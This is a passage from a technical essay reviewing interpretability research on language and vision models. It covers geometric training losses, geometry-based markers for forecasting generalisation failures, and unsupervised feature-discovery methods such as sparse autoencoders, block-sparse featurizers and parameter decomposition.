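| Ordinary fine-tuning, best LoRA | 100% | 78.0% | 58.6% | 71.9% |
| Geometric training, best LoRA | 96.8% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 73.3% |

The overall difference between the two LoRAs is too small to mean anything, since repeated runs of geometric training varied by about four points. Both LoRAs were also chosen as the best of many configurations after the results were known. When Todd and colleagues instead chose configurations by accuracy on sums from 25 to 36, both methods scored 62.8%.

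Geometric training has a clearer advantage on large sums. It did better on sums above 36 in 73 of 85 pairs of LoRAs matched by layer and rank. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to learn the trained range very well but generalize only about one calendar cycle beyond it. More data solves this problem here, since ordinary fine-tuning on sums up to 96 got every question right.

Two controls show that both the directions and the positions in the target matter. Training towards ideal circles in random directions gave 28.4% accuracy, worse than before. Training in the right directions but with the positions shuffled gave 10.2%, close to the 8% expected from guessing.

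### Line breaks and a helix

For the second task, the researchers wrapped web documents at widths of 1 to 300 characters and had Llama predict the line breaks. The error is how many characters short of the width its first predicted break falls, allowing for the length of the next word. A predicted break can be too early but not too late, because the text never runs past the width.

Llama's character counts at layer 5 form a simpler curve than Haiku's. Three dimensions contain 96.8% of the variation between the average activations for each count, and the curve looks like one turn of a helix. The ideal position of the count $v$ was therefore

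$$u_v=\left(\cos\frac{2\pi v}{155},\ \sin\frac{2\pi v}{155},\ \frac{v}{155}\right)$$

Geometric training and ordinary fine-tuning both used LoRAs of the same rank in the first six layers, trained on line widths from 20 to 150 characters. Geometric training reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, and ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 4.6. Most of the gap comes from passages where the model has only one to three earlier lines from which to infer the width. With five or more, the two methods differ by about 0.4 characters. The original model sometimes breaks a line 40 to 100 characters early. Geometric training removed many of these large errors, but small errors became more common.

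Ordinary fine-tuning produced the best line breaks but barely changed how closely the model's readouts fit a helix. An ideal helix accounts for 69% of the variation in the original model's readouts, 73% after ordinary fine-tuning and 93% after geometric training.

### Copying the better shapes into the original model

Copying the cleaner circles from the retrained model into the original raised accuracy on the month questions only from 36.3% to 37.3%, about what Todd and colleagues got by copying random directions. If the cleaner circles had fixed the month answers, copying them should have fixed many of the original model's answers too. Copying the helix had a similarly small effect, reducing the error only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters.

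The improvement is nonetheless present in the activations. The researchers compared the two models' activations at layer 18 and found the directions in which they differed most. Copying 16 of these directions raised accuracy on months to 68.9%, and copying 64 raised it to 73.0%, almost the full gain. For line breaks, the change was spread across more directions. At layer 5, copying 64 directions gave no improvement, and copying 1,024 recovered about 68% of the gain.

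To find out what the 16 directions contain, they replaced each question's coordinates with the average over all questions with the same sum. Accuracy was still 60.5%. It was about 22% when they averaged over questions with the same offset, and about 21% when they averaged over questions with the same starting month. They conclude that training on cleaner inputs also led the model to build a cleaner sum, outside the circles they had targeted.

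This reading is reasonable, but the sum also determines the month, so those averages might contain the finished answer instead. Averaging over questions with the same answer but different sums would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Was the targeted geometry the cause?

Timing may explain part of the puzzle for calendar months. Llama uses the starting month much less after layer 18 adds it to the offset. Todd and colleagues patched activations that already contain the sum, so they probably copied the input circles after the model had mostly stopped using them. If so, training may have improved the inputs in earlier layers, where the adder could use them, and the circles at layer 18 may only reflect that improvement. Copying the circles just before the addition would test this.

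But the trained circles can't contain all the information needed to find the right month. Offsets of 7 and 27 have the same ideal position on all four circles, yet seven months after January is August and 27 months after is April. Training on period 2 alone, which separates only odd numbers from even ones, raised accuracy to about 63%. Knowing whether the starting month and offset are odd or even narrows the answer only to six months, so this training must have improved something besides the feature it targeted.

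For line breaks, the explanation seems to be that the model makes little use of the directions the probes found, even though researchers can read the count from them. Deleting the three directions of the helix readout hardly affected line breaks at widths up to 150. By contrast, deleting the three principal components of the average counts raised the error at width 150 from 7.6 characters to 22.5, so the model seems to get the count mostly from directions other than those the probes found.

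Oddly, training towards an ideal helix in those more important directions barely helped, leaving an error of 13.2 characters. An engineer who sensibly targeted the directions the model uses would have got a worse result.

Other training targets show how much the curved shape itself adds:

| Training target | Months, accuracy | Line breaks, error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.3% | 13.5 |
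| The number itself, read by a linear probe | 45.9% | 7.9 |
| Evenly spaced points on a straight line | 60.5% | 8.4 |
| The model's own averages, scaled up | 61.9% | 9.0 |
| Ideal circles or helix | 73.3% | 7.3 |
| Ideal shape in random directions | 28.4% | 10.6 |

In month arithmetic, evenly spaced points on a line gave about two-thirds of the improvement that the circles gave. For line breaks, training the model so that a fixed linear probe read out the plain count gave 90% of the improvement that the helix gave, and even a helix in random directions gave nearly half. The circles do help with month arithmetic, but there is little evidence that the helix matters much for line breaks.

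Todd and colleagues call their results a "functional validation" of the earlier accounts of both mechanisms, but acknowledge that the training has benefits beyond the representations it targets. The validation claim is better supported for months, where the random and shuffled targets failed and the loss worked best around layers 18 to 20, near the known adder. The experiments show that a geometric target can be a useful training signal, but they don't establish that the model improved because its representations took that shape.

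### A complication for the earlier diagnosis

Todd and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train a LoRA on the MLP of a single layer of Llama. In the earlier layers, a LoRA with a rank of up to 8 fixed almost all month errors on sums from 25 to 36, but after about layer 14 it barely helped. This surprised the researchers because Feucht and colleagues had traced many of Llama's month errors to the conversion of a correct sum into a month, which happens after layer 18, so an engineer might expect to repair them in the later layers.

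Training all the weights in the later half of the model did fix every question in the trained range, so a repair there is possible. But it generalized less well to new sums, scoring 57.3% on sums from 25 to 48, while training the earlier half scored 76.7%.

The patching results suggest how both findings could be true. The original model's later layers produced many more correct months when they received the retrained model's averages for each sum. These layers may convert a sum correctly only when it arrives in a form that the original model often fails to provide. Researchers can recover the right number from an activation that later layers can't use well, so finding the first wrong value doesn't necessarily show where to repair the model.

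### Side effects

The researchers also tested the retrained models on multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU), school maths problems (GSM8K) and the prediction of ordinary text. They measured text prediction by perplexity, where lower is better.

| | MMLU | GSM8K | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.4% | 52.5% | 7.75 |
| Months, ordinary fine-tuning | 65.0% | 53.5% | 7.78 |
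| Months, geometric training | 65.5% | 52.0% | 7.75 |
| Line breaks, ordinary fine-tuning | 64.9% | 52.5% | 7.80 |
| Line breaks, geometric training | 62.5% | 49.8% | 7.94 |

On the months task, neither method noticeably lowered benchmark scores. On the line-break task, geometric training lowered each benchmark score by almost three points, while ordinary fine-tuning fixed more errors and barely lowered the scores. Todd and colleagues rightly describe the losses as minor. They also suggest that detailed knowledge of a mechanism could allow "more surgical control" of training, but on this task the method that used such knowledge was less precise than ordinary fine-tuning.

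These benchmarks also have little to do with the behaviour that changed. Weekday and clock questions would be a better place to look for damage because they use the same adder as month questions, but the benchmarks don't cover them directly.

### What the method needs in advance

Both tasks suit the method unusually well. Other researchers had already found the mechanisms, the variables are numbers with a known order, and computing the right answer takes almost no work. The researchers still had to choose the layers, the periods and the size of the circles, and some of these choices mattered a great deal. For example, four periods worked best, and training on more than six gave worse results than training on period 2 alone.

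When correct answers are easy to obtain, there is little practical reason to avoid training on them. Todd and colleagues chose such tasks to compare the two methods, and they expect geometric training to be more useful where good outputs are scarce or hard to specify, as in models trained on biological data. But a suitable target shape may be just as hard to find in those cases. Honesty, for instance, has no agreed set of positions on a circle. The researchers write that the method still needs, among other things, automatic discovery of the relevant shapes and ways to choose an ideal version of them.

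### An earlier loss on an internal quantity

A loss on a model's internals doesn't have to involve a curve. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small language models from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. With ordinary training, both a two-layer model and a twelve-layer model got fewer than 1% of the products right. The middle digits were the problem, because each depends on many pairs of digits and on the carry from earlier columns.

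The researchers then studied a two-layer model that had learned the task from worked solutions, which they shortened step by step during training until only the answer remained. It kept track of a running sum for each column $k$, counting from the right:

$$\hat c_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j+r_{k-1}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are digits of the two numbers and $r_{k-1}$ is the amount carried. For 12 × 34, the second column gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the model should write 0 and carry 1.

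Bai and colleagues added a second loss to ordinary training, which penalized errors in predicting this running sum with a linear readout from two attention heads. The two-layer model then reached 99% accuracy without any worked solutions. This is a larger gain than geometric training achieved on either of its tasks, though Bai and colleagues also kept the loss on outputs.

The researchers also found digits arranged as the corners of a pentagonal prism in the model that had learned from worked solutions, but the new loss didn't use that shape. It helped because they knew which intermediate number the model needed. They say this remedy is specific to multiplication. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes their explanation of the difficulty, attributing it to writing the numbers as a one-dimensional sequence. It reports that a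 model with 321 parameters is enough when the digits' products form a two-dimensional grid.

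## Forecasting failures from measurements of shape alone

Foreseeing failures requires more knowledge of a model's internals than Goodfire's other three promises. Gurnee and colleagues traced how Haiku counts characters before they found that a stray `@@` could disrupt the count. Doctors often predict illness with less knowledge of its mechanism. They use cholesterol to estimate the risk of heart disease, and they knew about the link well before anyone had mapped how the body processes fats. A measurement that predicts illness, whether or not anyone can explain why, is called a *biomarker*.

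In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for the equivalent in neural networks. They wanted to use a network's activations on familiar images to compute a number that would predict how useful the network would be on unfamiliar ones, without needing to know what its features mean or how it combines them.

### Measuring a cloud of activations

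In the last layer before an image classifier's output, each image is a point, and all the pictures of cats form a cloud. A common way to measure the dimension of such a cloud is the *participation ratio*:

$$D_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the cloud along its $i$-th principal direction. Suppose the variances are 4, 4, 1 and 1. The ratio is $10^2/34\approx 2.9$ rather than 4, because the two weaker directions count for less than the two strong ones. If the network reshapes the cloud so that the variances become 9, 1, 0 and 0, the total stays the same but the ratio falls to $10^2/82\approx 1.2$, and the cloud is close to a line.

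The participation ratio treats each class separately. It counts a direction in which cats vary even if that direction has no bearing on telling cats from dogs. Chou and colleagues prefer measures from a theory of how easily a flat boundary can separate two clouds. Imagine projecting the cat and dog clouds onto a random space with fewer dimensions and checking whether a flat boundary still separates them. The smallest number of dimensions at which this works at least half the time is

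$$N_{\text{crit}}=\frac{P\,D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\left(1+R_{\text{eff}}^{-2}\right)}$$

where $P$ is the number of classes and $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the spread of a cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. The *effective dimension*, $D_{\text{eff}}$, measures how many directions the cloud spreads in, giving more weight to the points that matter most for the boundary. The *effective utility*, $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$, runs from 0 to 1. It falls when the network packs the images of a class closer together without making the classes easier to separate.

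With two classes, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9, reducing the effective dimension from 10 to 5 lowers $N_{\text{crit}}$ from about 11.1 to about 5.6. Compression therefore helps with the classes the network was trained on, but it may hurt with new ones. For example, a network trained only to sort pictures into cats, ships and a few other classes can discard the shape of petals, which would be needed if someone later used the network on flowers.

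### Which measures predicted poor results on new classes

The researchers trained five kinds of image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each kind, they tried two optimisers (the procedures that update the weights), four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (which keeps the weights small) and three random seeds. Accuracy barely distinguishes the trained networks, since they all classified more than 99% of their training images and between 88% and 95% of their test images correctly.

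The new classes came from CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes don't overlap with the original ten, and in some runs from the much larger ImageNet. A network trained on ten classes has no output for an eleventh, so the researchers froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its activations. "Failure" here means that the activations are a poor basis for the new task, not that the original network gives a wrong answer.

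A poster by Chou and colleagues lists the correlation between each measure and accuracy on the new classes for 16 combinations of network, optimiser and new dataset. The table gives the extremes for some of them.

| Measure on familiar test images | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Effective utility | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Average distance within a class | 0.35 | 0.92 |
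| Participation ratio | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Spread within classes relative to spread between them | −0.50 | 0.89 |
| Uncertainty of the outputs (entropy) | −0.75 | 0.85 |
| Test accuracy | −0.96 | 0.76 |

Networks with more compressed clouds did worse on new classes in all 16 combinations. A correlation of 0.62 accounts for 38% of the variation in accuracy, and one of 0.95 for 90%, so the forecast ranges from useful to very good. Test accuracy was a poor guide to performance on new classes. Its correlation was negative in nine of the 16 combinations, and for VGG-19 the versions with the best test scores were nearly always the worst on new classes. For ResNet-18 with the other optimiser, however, the correlation was 0.76, so nobody would know beforehand whether to choose the version with the highest or lowest test score.

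The theory matters less than the table's first two rows suggest, because the average distance between images of the same class also had the right sign every time, and it takes one line of code to compute.

Each correlation compares networks of one kind that differ only in learning rate, weight decay and seed. Those settings might cause both the compression and the poor results, in which case the marker would only reflect how the network was trained. The rule applies only to networks that have learned the original task about equally well, because untrained networks have high-dimensional clouds yet generalise badly. It also covers only one sort of unfamiliar data. When the researchers kept the ten original classes but added noise, fog or pixelation to the pictures, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not always a reliable one.

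### Choosing between two published versions

The practical test used 20 network designs from the software library PyTorch, each with an older and a newer set of trained weights. The newer weights always score higher on ImageNet, the dataset both sets were trained on. Chou and colleagues predicted that whichever set had the higher effective dimension and utility would do better on nine other datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. They made no prediction if the two measures disagreed or the gap was within measurement error.

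For the small network RegNet X 1.6GF, the newer weights raise ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7% and lower the effective dimension from 11.35 to 9.19. But they also reduce accuracy on car models from 54.0% to 40.5%, and on aircraft from 40.4% to 23.0%. A developer who chose weights by their published ImageNet accuracy would have picked the set that does much worse on both tasks. The lower effective dimension correctly signaled this drop.

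Over 14 designs, the predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. The paper compares this with 37% for choosing by ImageNet accuracy. That baseline is easy to beat, since it amounts to always choosing the newer weights, which usually did worse. Always choosing the *older* weights would have been right in 85 comparisons, or 67%. The markers' whole advantage over that rule comes from one design, Wide ResNet, where they correctly favoured the newer weights. Eight of the 14 designs belong to a single family, RegNet, so they are hardly independent tests. On the two largest vision transformers, a more recent type of network, the markers were right in only 5 of 18 comparisons.

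Still, a developer wouldn't have known in advance that older was better, and the markers pointed to the right choice more often than not. Several other measures of shape did about as well, with accuracies from 62% to 76%. This lends some support to the general idea but doesn't show what goes wrong inside the networks. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also argues that geometric measures in general have this problem, because different geometric changes fit the same pattern of failure, so a useful measure has to distinguish between explanations as well as predict.

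The difference between versions also shrinks with more training. When the researchers retrained all the weights on flowers or cars, instead of adding a linear classifier to a frozen network, both versions performed similarly.

### Forecasts from markers and from mechanisms

A marker of this kind is easy to measure because it takes only 50 images from each class, compares classes two at a time, and needs no examples of the unfamiliar data. It can help a team choose between versions of a model before deployment. But it gives one number for a whole network, so it can't be used to identify which photographs the new classifier will get wrong or which part of the network to repair.

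Chou and colleagues suggest trying to train networks so that their clouds stay high-dimensional. This might not prevent failures, because a marker can predict an outcome without causing it. For example, people with high levels of HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, but torcetrapib, a drug that raised HDL, increased deaths in a large trial that ended in 2006.

A pattern inside a model can even predict an outcome that it works against. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports experiments with many small models on two language tasks, one of them classifying strings of brackets. Certain attention patterns predicted which models would apply a rule based on nested structure to unseen data, even where interventions suggested that they suppressed this behaviour. An engineer who strengthened the patterns to improve generalisation might have made it worse.

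Knowing the mechanism a model uses allows a more specific forecast. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model's answer to an unfamiliar question is correct. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds, and the unfamiliar version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. The researchers start with a known account of the task, in which the model checks each bound and combines the results, and use distributed alignment search to find where the activations hold those intermediate values. They then copy the values from the unfamiliar question into familiar questions that the model answers correctly. If the model now gives the answer it gave to the unfamiliar question, that answer probably came through the usual mechanism and is more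 likely to be right.

Across five tasks, this method improved the average score for ranking correct answers above wrong ones by 13.84% over earlier methods. The benefit appeared mainly on unfamiliar questions, while on familiar ones the method did about as well as the model's own confidence. It requires substantial preparation, because someone must already have worked out the mechanism and collected questions with known answers. The model also has to process each new question before the method can judge it, so the method can warn of a likely error on that question but can't forecast failures months ahead.

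Goodfire claims only that full understanding would be enough to "know exactly when models will fail", so neither result contradicts it. But both weaken the case for waiting for full understanding before trying to forecast failures. Chou and colleagues got a rough ranking without using any knowledge of the mechanism, and Huang and colleagues got useful predictions on some tasks where researchers know only part of it. Exact predictions might still require full understanding. A team deciding which of two models to release may not need that precision, but a correlation across models is little help to a team that has to rule out one rare and dangerous failure.

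### Markers in language models

Chou and colleagues tested only image networks and leave language models to future work, so their rule of preferring the higher dimension may not carry over. In language models, *Less is More* (2025) found that a sustained drop in the local dimension of the activations during training predicted better generalisation. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) likewise found lower dimension in the last layer of the better-performing Llama models, but calls the measure a "weak proxy". These results don't directly conflict with the image study, since low dimension also goes with good accuracy on familiar classes of image. But an engineer who used the rule to choose between language models could easily pick the wrong one.

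Other measures have had partial success. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in 108 small models with 4 to 75 million parameters, the number of dimensions the final weight matrix effectively uses was "predictive but not deterministic" of performance. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) reports fewer failures in models that handle both pictures and text where the representations of images and language are better aligned. This alignment is a marker across models, much like the one for image networks.

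The closest approach to forecasting individual failures comes from Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*. They considered questions that combine two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, and kept only those where the model knows both facts separately. They recorded the activation for each simple question ("author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell"), subtracted the average for similar questions, and measured the angle between the two. For two vectors $a_f$ and $a_g$, their interference score comes to

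$$\text{CI}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert\cos(a_f,a_g)\rvert$$

which is 0 for perpendicular activations, 0.25 at an angle of 60 degrees and 0.5 for parallel ones. The reasoning is that later layers may confuse concepts in superposition if their directions are too similar.

Llama 3.2 3B failed more often on combined questions with higher scores. When the researchers grouped the questions by score, the correlation between score and accuracy was −0.855, though averaging within groups makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single questions. They found similar patterns in OLMo 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. Testers can use the score to choose which combinations to test, which a single number per model wouldn't allow, and they can do so without knowing how the model combines the facts.

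Predicting failures saves little work on two-fact questions, because asking the combined question takes no more work than asking its two parts. It saves more on translated questions. Lu and colleagues compared the activation for a fact in English with the main directions of variation in ordinary text from another language, and used the overlap to predict whether the model would get the fact wrong in that language. This beat the baseline for every language they tried on Llama 3.2 3B. It failed for Chinese on Qwen2.5 14B, possibly because Qwen's training in both languages lets it represent facts directly in Chinese. A developer could rank questions by this overlap to decide which ones to pay a translator for, but would first need to test some questions to choose which layer to use, as the researchers did with a tenth of theirs.

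## Searching a model for structure without labels

The successes with weekdays, months and line widths started from concepts researchers already knew. To find an unexpected failure or a hidden goal, engineers need a method that finds candidate structures in activations or weights without labels. They also need to know how much of the model those candidates leave out.

### Covering a circle with straight lines

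The sparse autoencoder is the most widely used method of this kind. (Auditors have searched for hidden objectives with it, and Google DeepMind's researchers have reported disappointing results with it on practical tasks.) It turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, then multiplies that list by a table $D$ whose rows are the features' directions, each of length 1. Training adjusts $D$ and a second table, $W$, to minimise

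$$\lVert x-zD\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathcal R(z),\qquad z=\mathrm{ReLU}(xW)$$

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation. The second penalises active features, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Many SAEs instead keep only the $k$ strongest features. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature can add its direction but never subtract it.

Suppose hue lies on a circle of radius 1 and the SAE can use only one active feature to represent it. With 12 evenly spaced directions, a hue halfway between two of them is 15 degrees from each, so reconstructing it from either one leaves an error of $\sin 15^\circ\approx 0.26$. With 24 directions, this error falls to 0.13. A larger SAE can therefore keep lowering its error by dividing the circle more finely. If two features may be active at once, three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every hue exactly. The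 objective does not reward this second solution over the first, and neither solution records that the features belong together.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. In *compact capture*, a small fixed group of features, about as many as the dimensions the curve occupies, rebuilds every point on it. In *shattering*, different points activate almost entirely different features, as with the 12 directions for hue. In *dilution*, points share many of their features, but no small group rebuilds the whole curve.

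The researchers first tested SAEs on artificial data. They took eight shapes (circles, spheres, doughnuts, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, discs and line segments), made six versions of each, and placed all 48 at random angles in a 128-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was the sum of points from a few shapes. The SAEs had 512 features, and the researchers varied how many could be active at once. Compact capture was best when this limit was around four. With a lower limit, the shapes shattered, and with a much higher one, redundant features responded to the same points.

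The real test used five types of SAE trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 33,000 or 66,000 features. It reconstructed each known curve, such as temperature or the years of history, by adding one feature at a time, always the one that explained the most of what was still missing. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features passed the number of dimensions the curve occupies, so the SAEs had diluted the curve across extra features. For years, some features responded to the last digit, so they fired every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows that a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the temperature curve and one about extreme heat fires at the other.

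Bhalla and colleagues analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variation in the activations. Explained variation is the usual measure of what an SAE leaves out, but it measures how large the missing part is, not how much the model relies on it. In the line-break experiments, Llama barely used some of the directions that held the character count and depended heavily on others, and an SAE could miss either kind.

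### Grouping features that fire together

If an SAE breaks a curve into pieces, one remedy is to put the pieces back together after training. Engels and colleagues grouped features whose directions were similar, but features at opposite ends of a curve may point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues look at when features fire instead. They record whether each feature is on ($s_i=1$) or off ($s_i=-1$) for many activations and fit an *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

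$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,s_i s_j+\sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires overall. After controlling for all the other features, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if features $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together and negative if one tends to exclude the other. If two features coincide only because both tend to fire with a third, the model represents this through their couplings to the third feature.

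The method groups features that have strong couplings, whether positive or negative. A negative coupling can be a clue that two features cover different parts of the same scale. For example, the cold-weather and extreme-heat features should rarely fire on the same word. The researchers then plot the activations in the space spanned by each group's directions and look at the shape.

In a small test on three features each for colours, weekdays and temperature, the couplings separated the three concepts clearly, but similarity of direction did not. Counting how often one feature fires when another does worked about as well as the couplings. The researchers had used labels to choose these nine features. When run without labels on a whole SAE, the method recovered curves for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a previously undescribed curve that orders scientific passages by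 how much measurement error or imprecision they express.

The curve of similar-sounding words in the opening post of Goodfire's series shows what such grouping adds and what it still needs. Goodfire found the curve with an unsupervised method. Perfect rhymes with "-ore", such as "door", are at one end, near-rhymes such as "car" further along, and poor rhymes such as "wire" at the other end. The automatic labels of the curve's 23 features include "correlation", the token "Horde" ("especially in gaming or fantasy contexts"), and legal party names such as "Petitioner" and "Appellant".

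Only the order of words along the curve suggests that the features respond to sound. The labels alone suggest spelling, since 17 of the 23 concern words or fragments containing the letters "or". That explanation nearly fits, but "car" and "wire" don't contain those letters. The other six labels include human evolution, triangles and the boundaries between HTML tags. Either these labels are poor or the features respond to several unrelated things. Bhalla and colleagues consider the second possibility a general problem, because a feature that responds to several things fires alongside members of several groups. They call recovering curves after training "possible but unreliable".

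Nobody had to suggest rhyme for the search to find it, which is progress on the first prerequisite. But a person still had to look at the plot and recognise what the words had in common. This would be much harder for a curve that represents a quantity people have no word for, though it is easy for rhyme.

Goodfire also doesn't report whether the model uses the rhyme curve. A researcher could test this by asking for a couplet, moving the model's representation of the first line's last word along the curve, and checking whether the rhyme changes. Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama along curves for concepts such as temperature and colour, and its next-word probabilities changed smoothly. But they built those curves from labelled prompts, so the experiment provides little evidence about the new curve for scientific uncertainty.

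### Learning blocks of directions

Another remedy is to stop the curve from breaking up in the first place. A *block-sparse featurizer* is like an SAE whose smallest unit is a group of two or more directions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, also from Goodfire, derive it from the assumption that each activation is a sum of points from a few low-dimensional curves or surfaces, plus noise. The best code for an activation then minimises

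$$\tfrac12\lVert x-zD\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert z\rVert_{2,0}$$

where the last term counts the active blocks. An SAE pays for every active direction, but here a block costs the same whether it uses one of its directions or all of them. Strengths can also be negative, so a single block with two directions can represent a whole circle. The size of a block's contribution gives the strength of the concept, and its position within the block gives the value, such as which hue.

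On artificial sums of known shapes, three versions of the method recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each shape from a single block. A standard SAE recovered about 53% from its best match. With real activations there are no true shapes to compare against, so the researchers asked how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a chosen accuracy. For $k$ active blocks out of $G$, the cost is

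$$\log_2\binom{G}{k}+L(z)+L(r)+\tfrac1N L(D)$$

The four parts are the bits needed to name the active blocks, the bits for their strengths, the bits for the residual $r$ that the blocks fail to explain, and the bits for the dictionary, divided across $N$ activations. Naming 64 active features out of 32,768 takes about 664 bits. If the same directions form 8,192 blocks of four, naming 16 active blocks takes about 164 bits. Both codes also need 64 strengths. A block code is less flexible, so its residual could take more bits. In Fel and colleagues' tests on DINOv3, a large vision model, blocks still gave shorter descriptions than an SAE at every dictionary size they tried, and two to four directions per block was best.

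Because this score counts the residual, it is less misleading than one that ignores what a method misses, but it still depends on the chosen accuracy. Fel and colleagues set that accuracy by rounding DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely until performance suffered. Image classification tolerated losing about 20% of the variation, but depth estimation tolerated losing only about 10%. Rounding spreads small errors over the whole representation, whereas a featurizer may miss one concept entirely, so a loss that was harmless in the rounding test could be serious when a featurizer causes it.

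In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, Nick Cammarata and others found separate neurons that respond to curved lines at different angles. A single block covered every angle. Three waves, which repeat once, twice and three times per full turn, account for 89% of the block's variation. The second wave has the same value for a curve and the same curve turned upside down, which explains why some of the neurons responded to both.

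In DINOv3, one block tracked how brightly the sun lit an object, and another tracked the shadows. The training needed no labels, but to find these two blocks, the researchers rendered 12 objects under a moving sun and ranked all the blocks by how closely they tracked the sun. Someone who hadn't thought of lighting would have had to look through thousands of unnamed blocks.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether blocks affect behaviour in SDXL, a text-to-image model. They asked for a pretzel and set the pretzel block to different values during generation. The pretzels changed with the value, and nearby values gave similar images. Blocks for hats and coffee worked the same way. This shows that the model can respond to these blocks, but the evidence is a set of pictures, which doesn't measure side effects.

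They suspect that applying blocks directly to language would be a mistake, because they expect language representations to have other kinds of structure. Their strongest results are all from vision, so for now the method doesn't provide a way to search language models for structure without labels.

#### An independent check

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested the block method on sums of shapes drawn from 64 straight lines and 64 curved shapes. They gave it ideal settings by matching the number of active blocks to the number of shapes in each sum. It recovered 77% of the variation, against 36% for an SAE. Grouping the SAE's features after training raised its score to 65% when the shapes appeared independently, but only to 59% when some shapes tended to appear together. The block method's score stayed at 77%.

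Even so, blocks split some shapes, usually into two parts covering different dimensions. The shapes that split varied with the random starting point of training, and each shape ended up in a single block in at least one of ten runs. When eight active blocks were allowed instead of the correct four, every shape split. This is a practical concern because nobody knows how many concepts a real activation combines.

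Their solution is to make overlapping blocks compete, so that only the stronger one can fire on a given input. If two blocks come to overlap enough, the one that has won more often keeps the feature permanently. This raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90% in the harder version of the test. In brief experiments on DINOv3 and another vision model, CLIP, deleting and inserting blocks changed the targeted features, but most features were spread over several blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram had also tried to recover curves from ordinary SAEs of vision models by grouping features, including with an Ising-style analysis, with little success.

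### Splitting the weights into parts

A catalogue of curves would still not show how the model uses them. Llama, for example, adds ordinary numbers when it calculates with months, although their circular arrangement suggested rotation. Researchers can look for such operations directly with *parameter decomposition*, which splits a model's weights into simpler parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), from a team led by Goodfire, presents the first such decomposition of a complete language model, excluding the tables that translate between words and activations.

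They write each weight matrix as a sum:

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta$$

Each part, or *subcomponent*, measures how far an activation points along $v_c$ and adds that much of $u_c$ to the output. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. Whatever the subcomponents fail to reproduce goes into the remainder $\Delta$.

Any matrix can be split like this in endless ways, so the method needs a reason to prefer one. Bushnaq and colleagues want a split in which each input needs only a few parts. A second network looks at the model's activations and gives every subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token. The researchers then run the model with altered weights:

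$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^{\top}+m_\Delta\Delta,\qquad g_c\le m_c\le 1$$

A part with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while parts with an importance of 0 and the remainder can be on, off or anywhere between. If the importances are right, varying them in this way should not change the output.

The training objective has five terms. The first two penalise changes in the output, one when the settings $m$ are random and the other when an optimiser picks them to do as much damage as possible. The third penalises giving parts any importance. The fourth penalises using the same part too often, which discourages parts that combine unrelated jobs. The fifth keeps $\Delta$ small.

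The damaging settings are meant to rule out fake explanations. Suppose someone invents a separate part for every sentence in the training data, which gives the right output for that sentence and is marked as unimportant for all others. With only the important parts on, this reproduces the model perfectly, but it is just a table of answers. It fails once some of the supposedly unimportant parts are also on, because they interfere. The alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues relied on the same trick, and here the training objective guards against it.

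It also helps with feature splitting in SAEs. Larger SAEs tend to use all the features they have room for, but when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

### How much of the model the parts account for

The model has 67 million parameters in four layers. By the main count, about 10,000 subcomponents are in use, and on average 205 of them matter at any one token. To measure what this account leaves out, Bushnaq and colleagues tested how well the model predicts text with different parts switched on. They expressed each score as the fraction of the original training the model had needed to predict text equally well.

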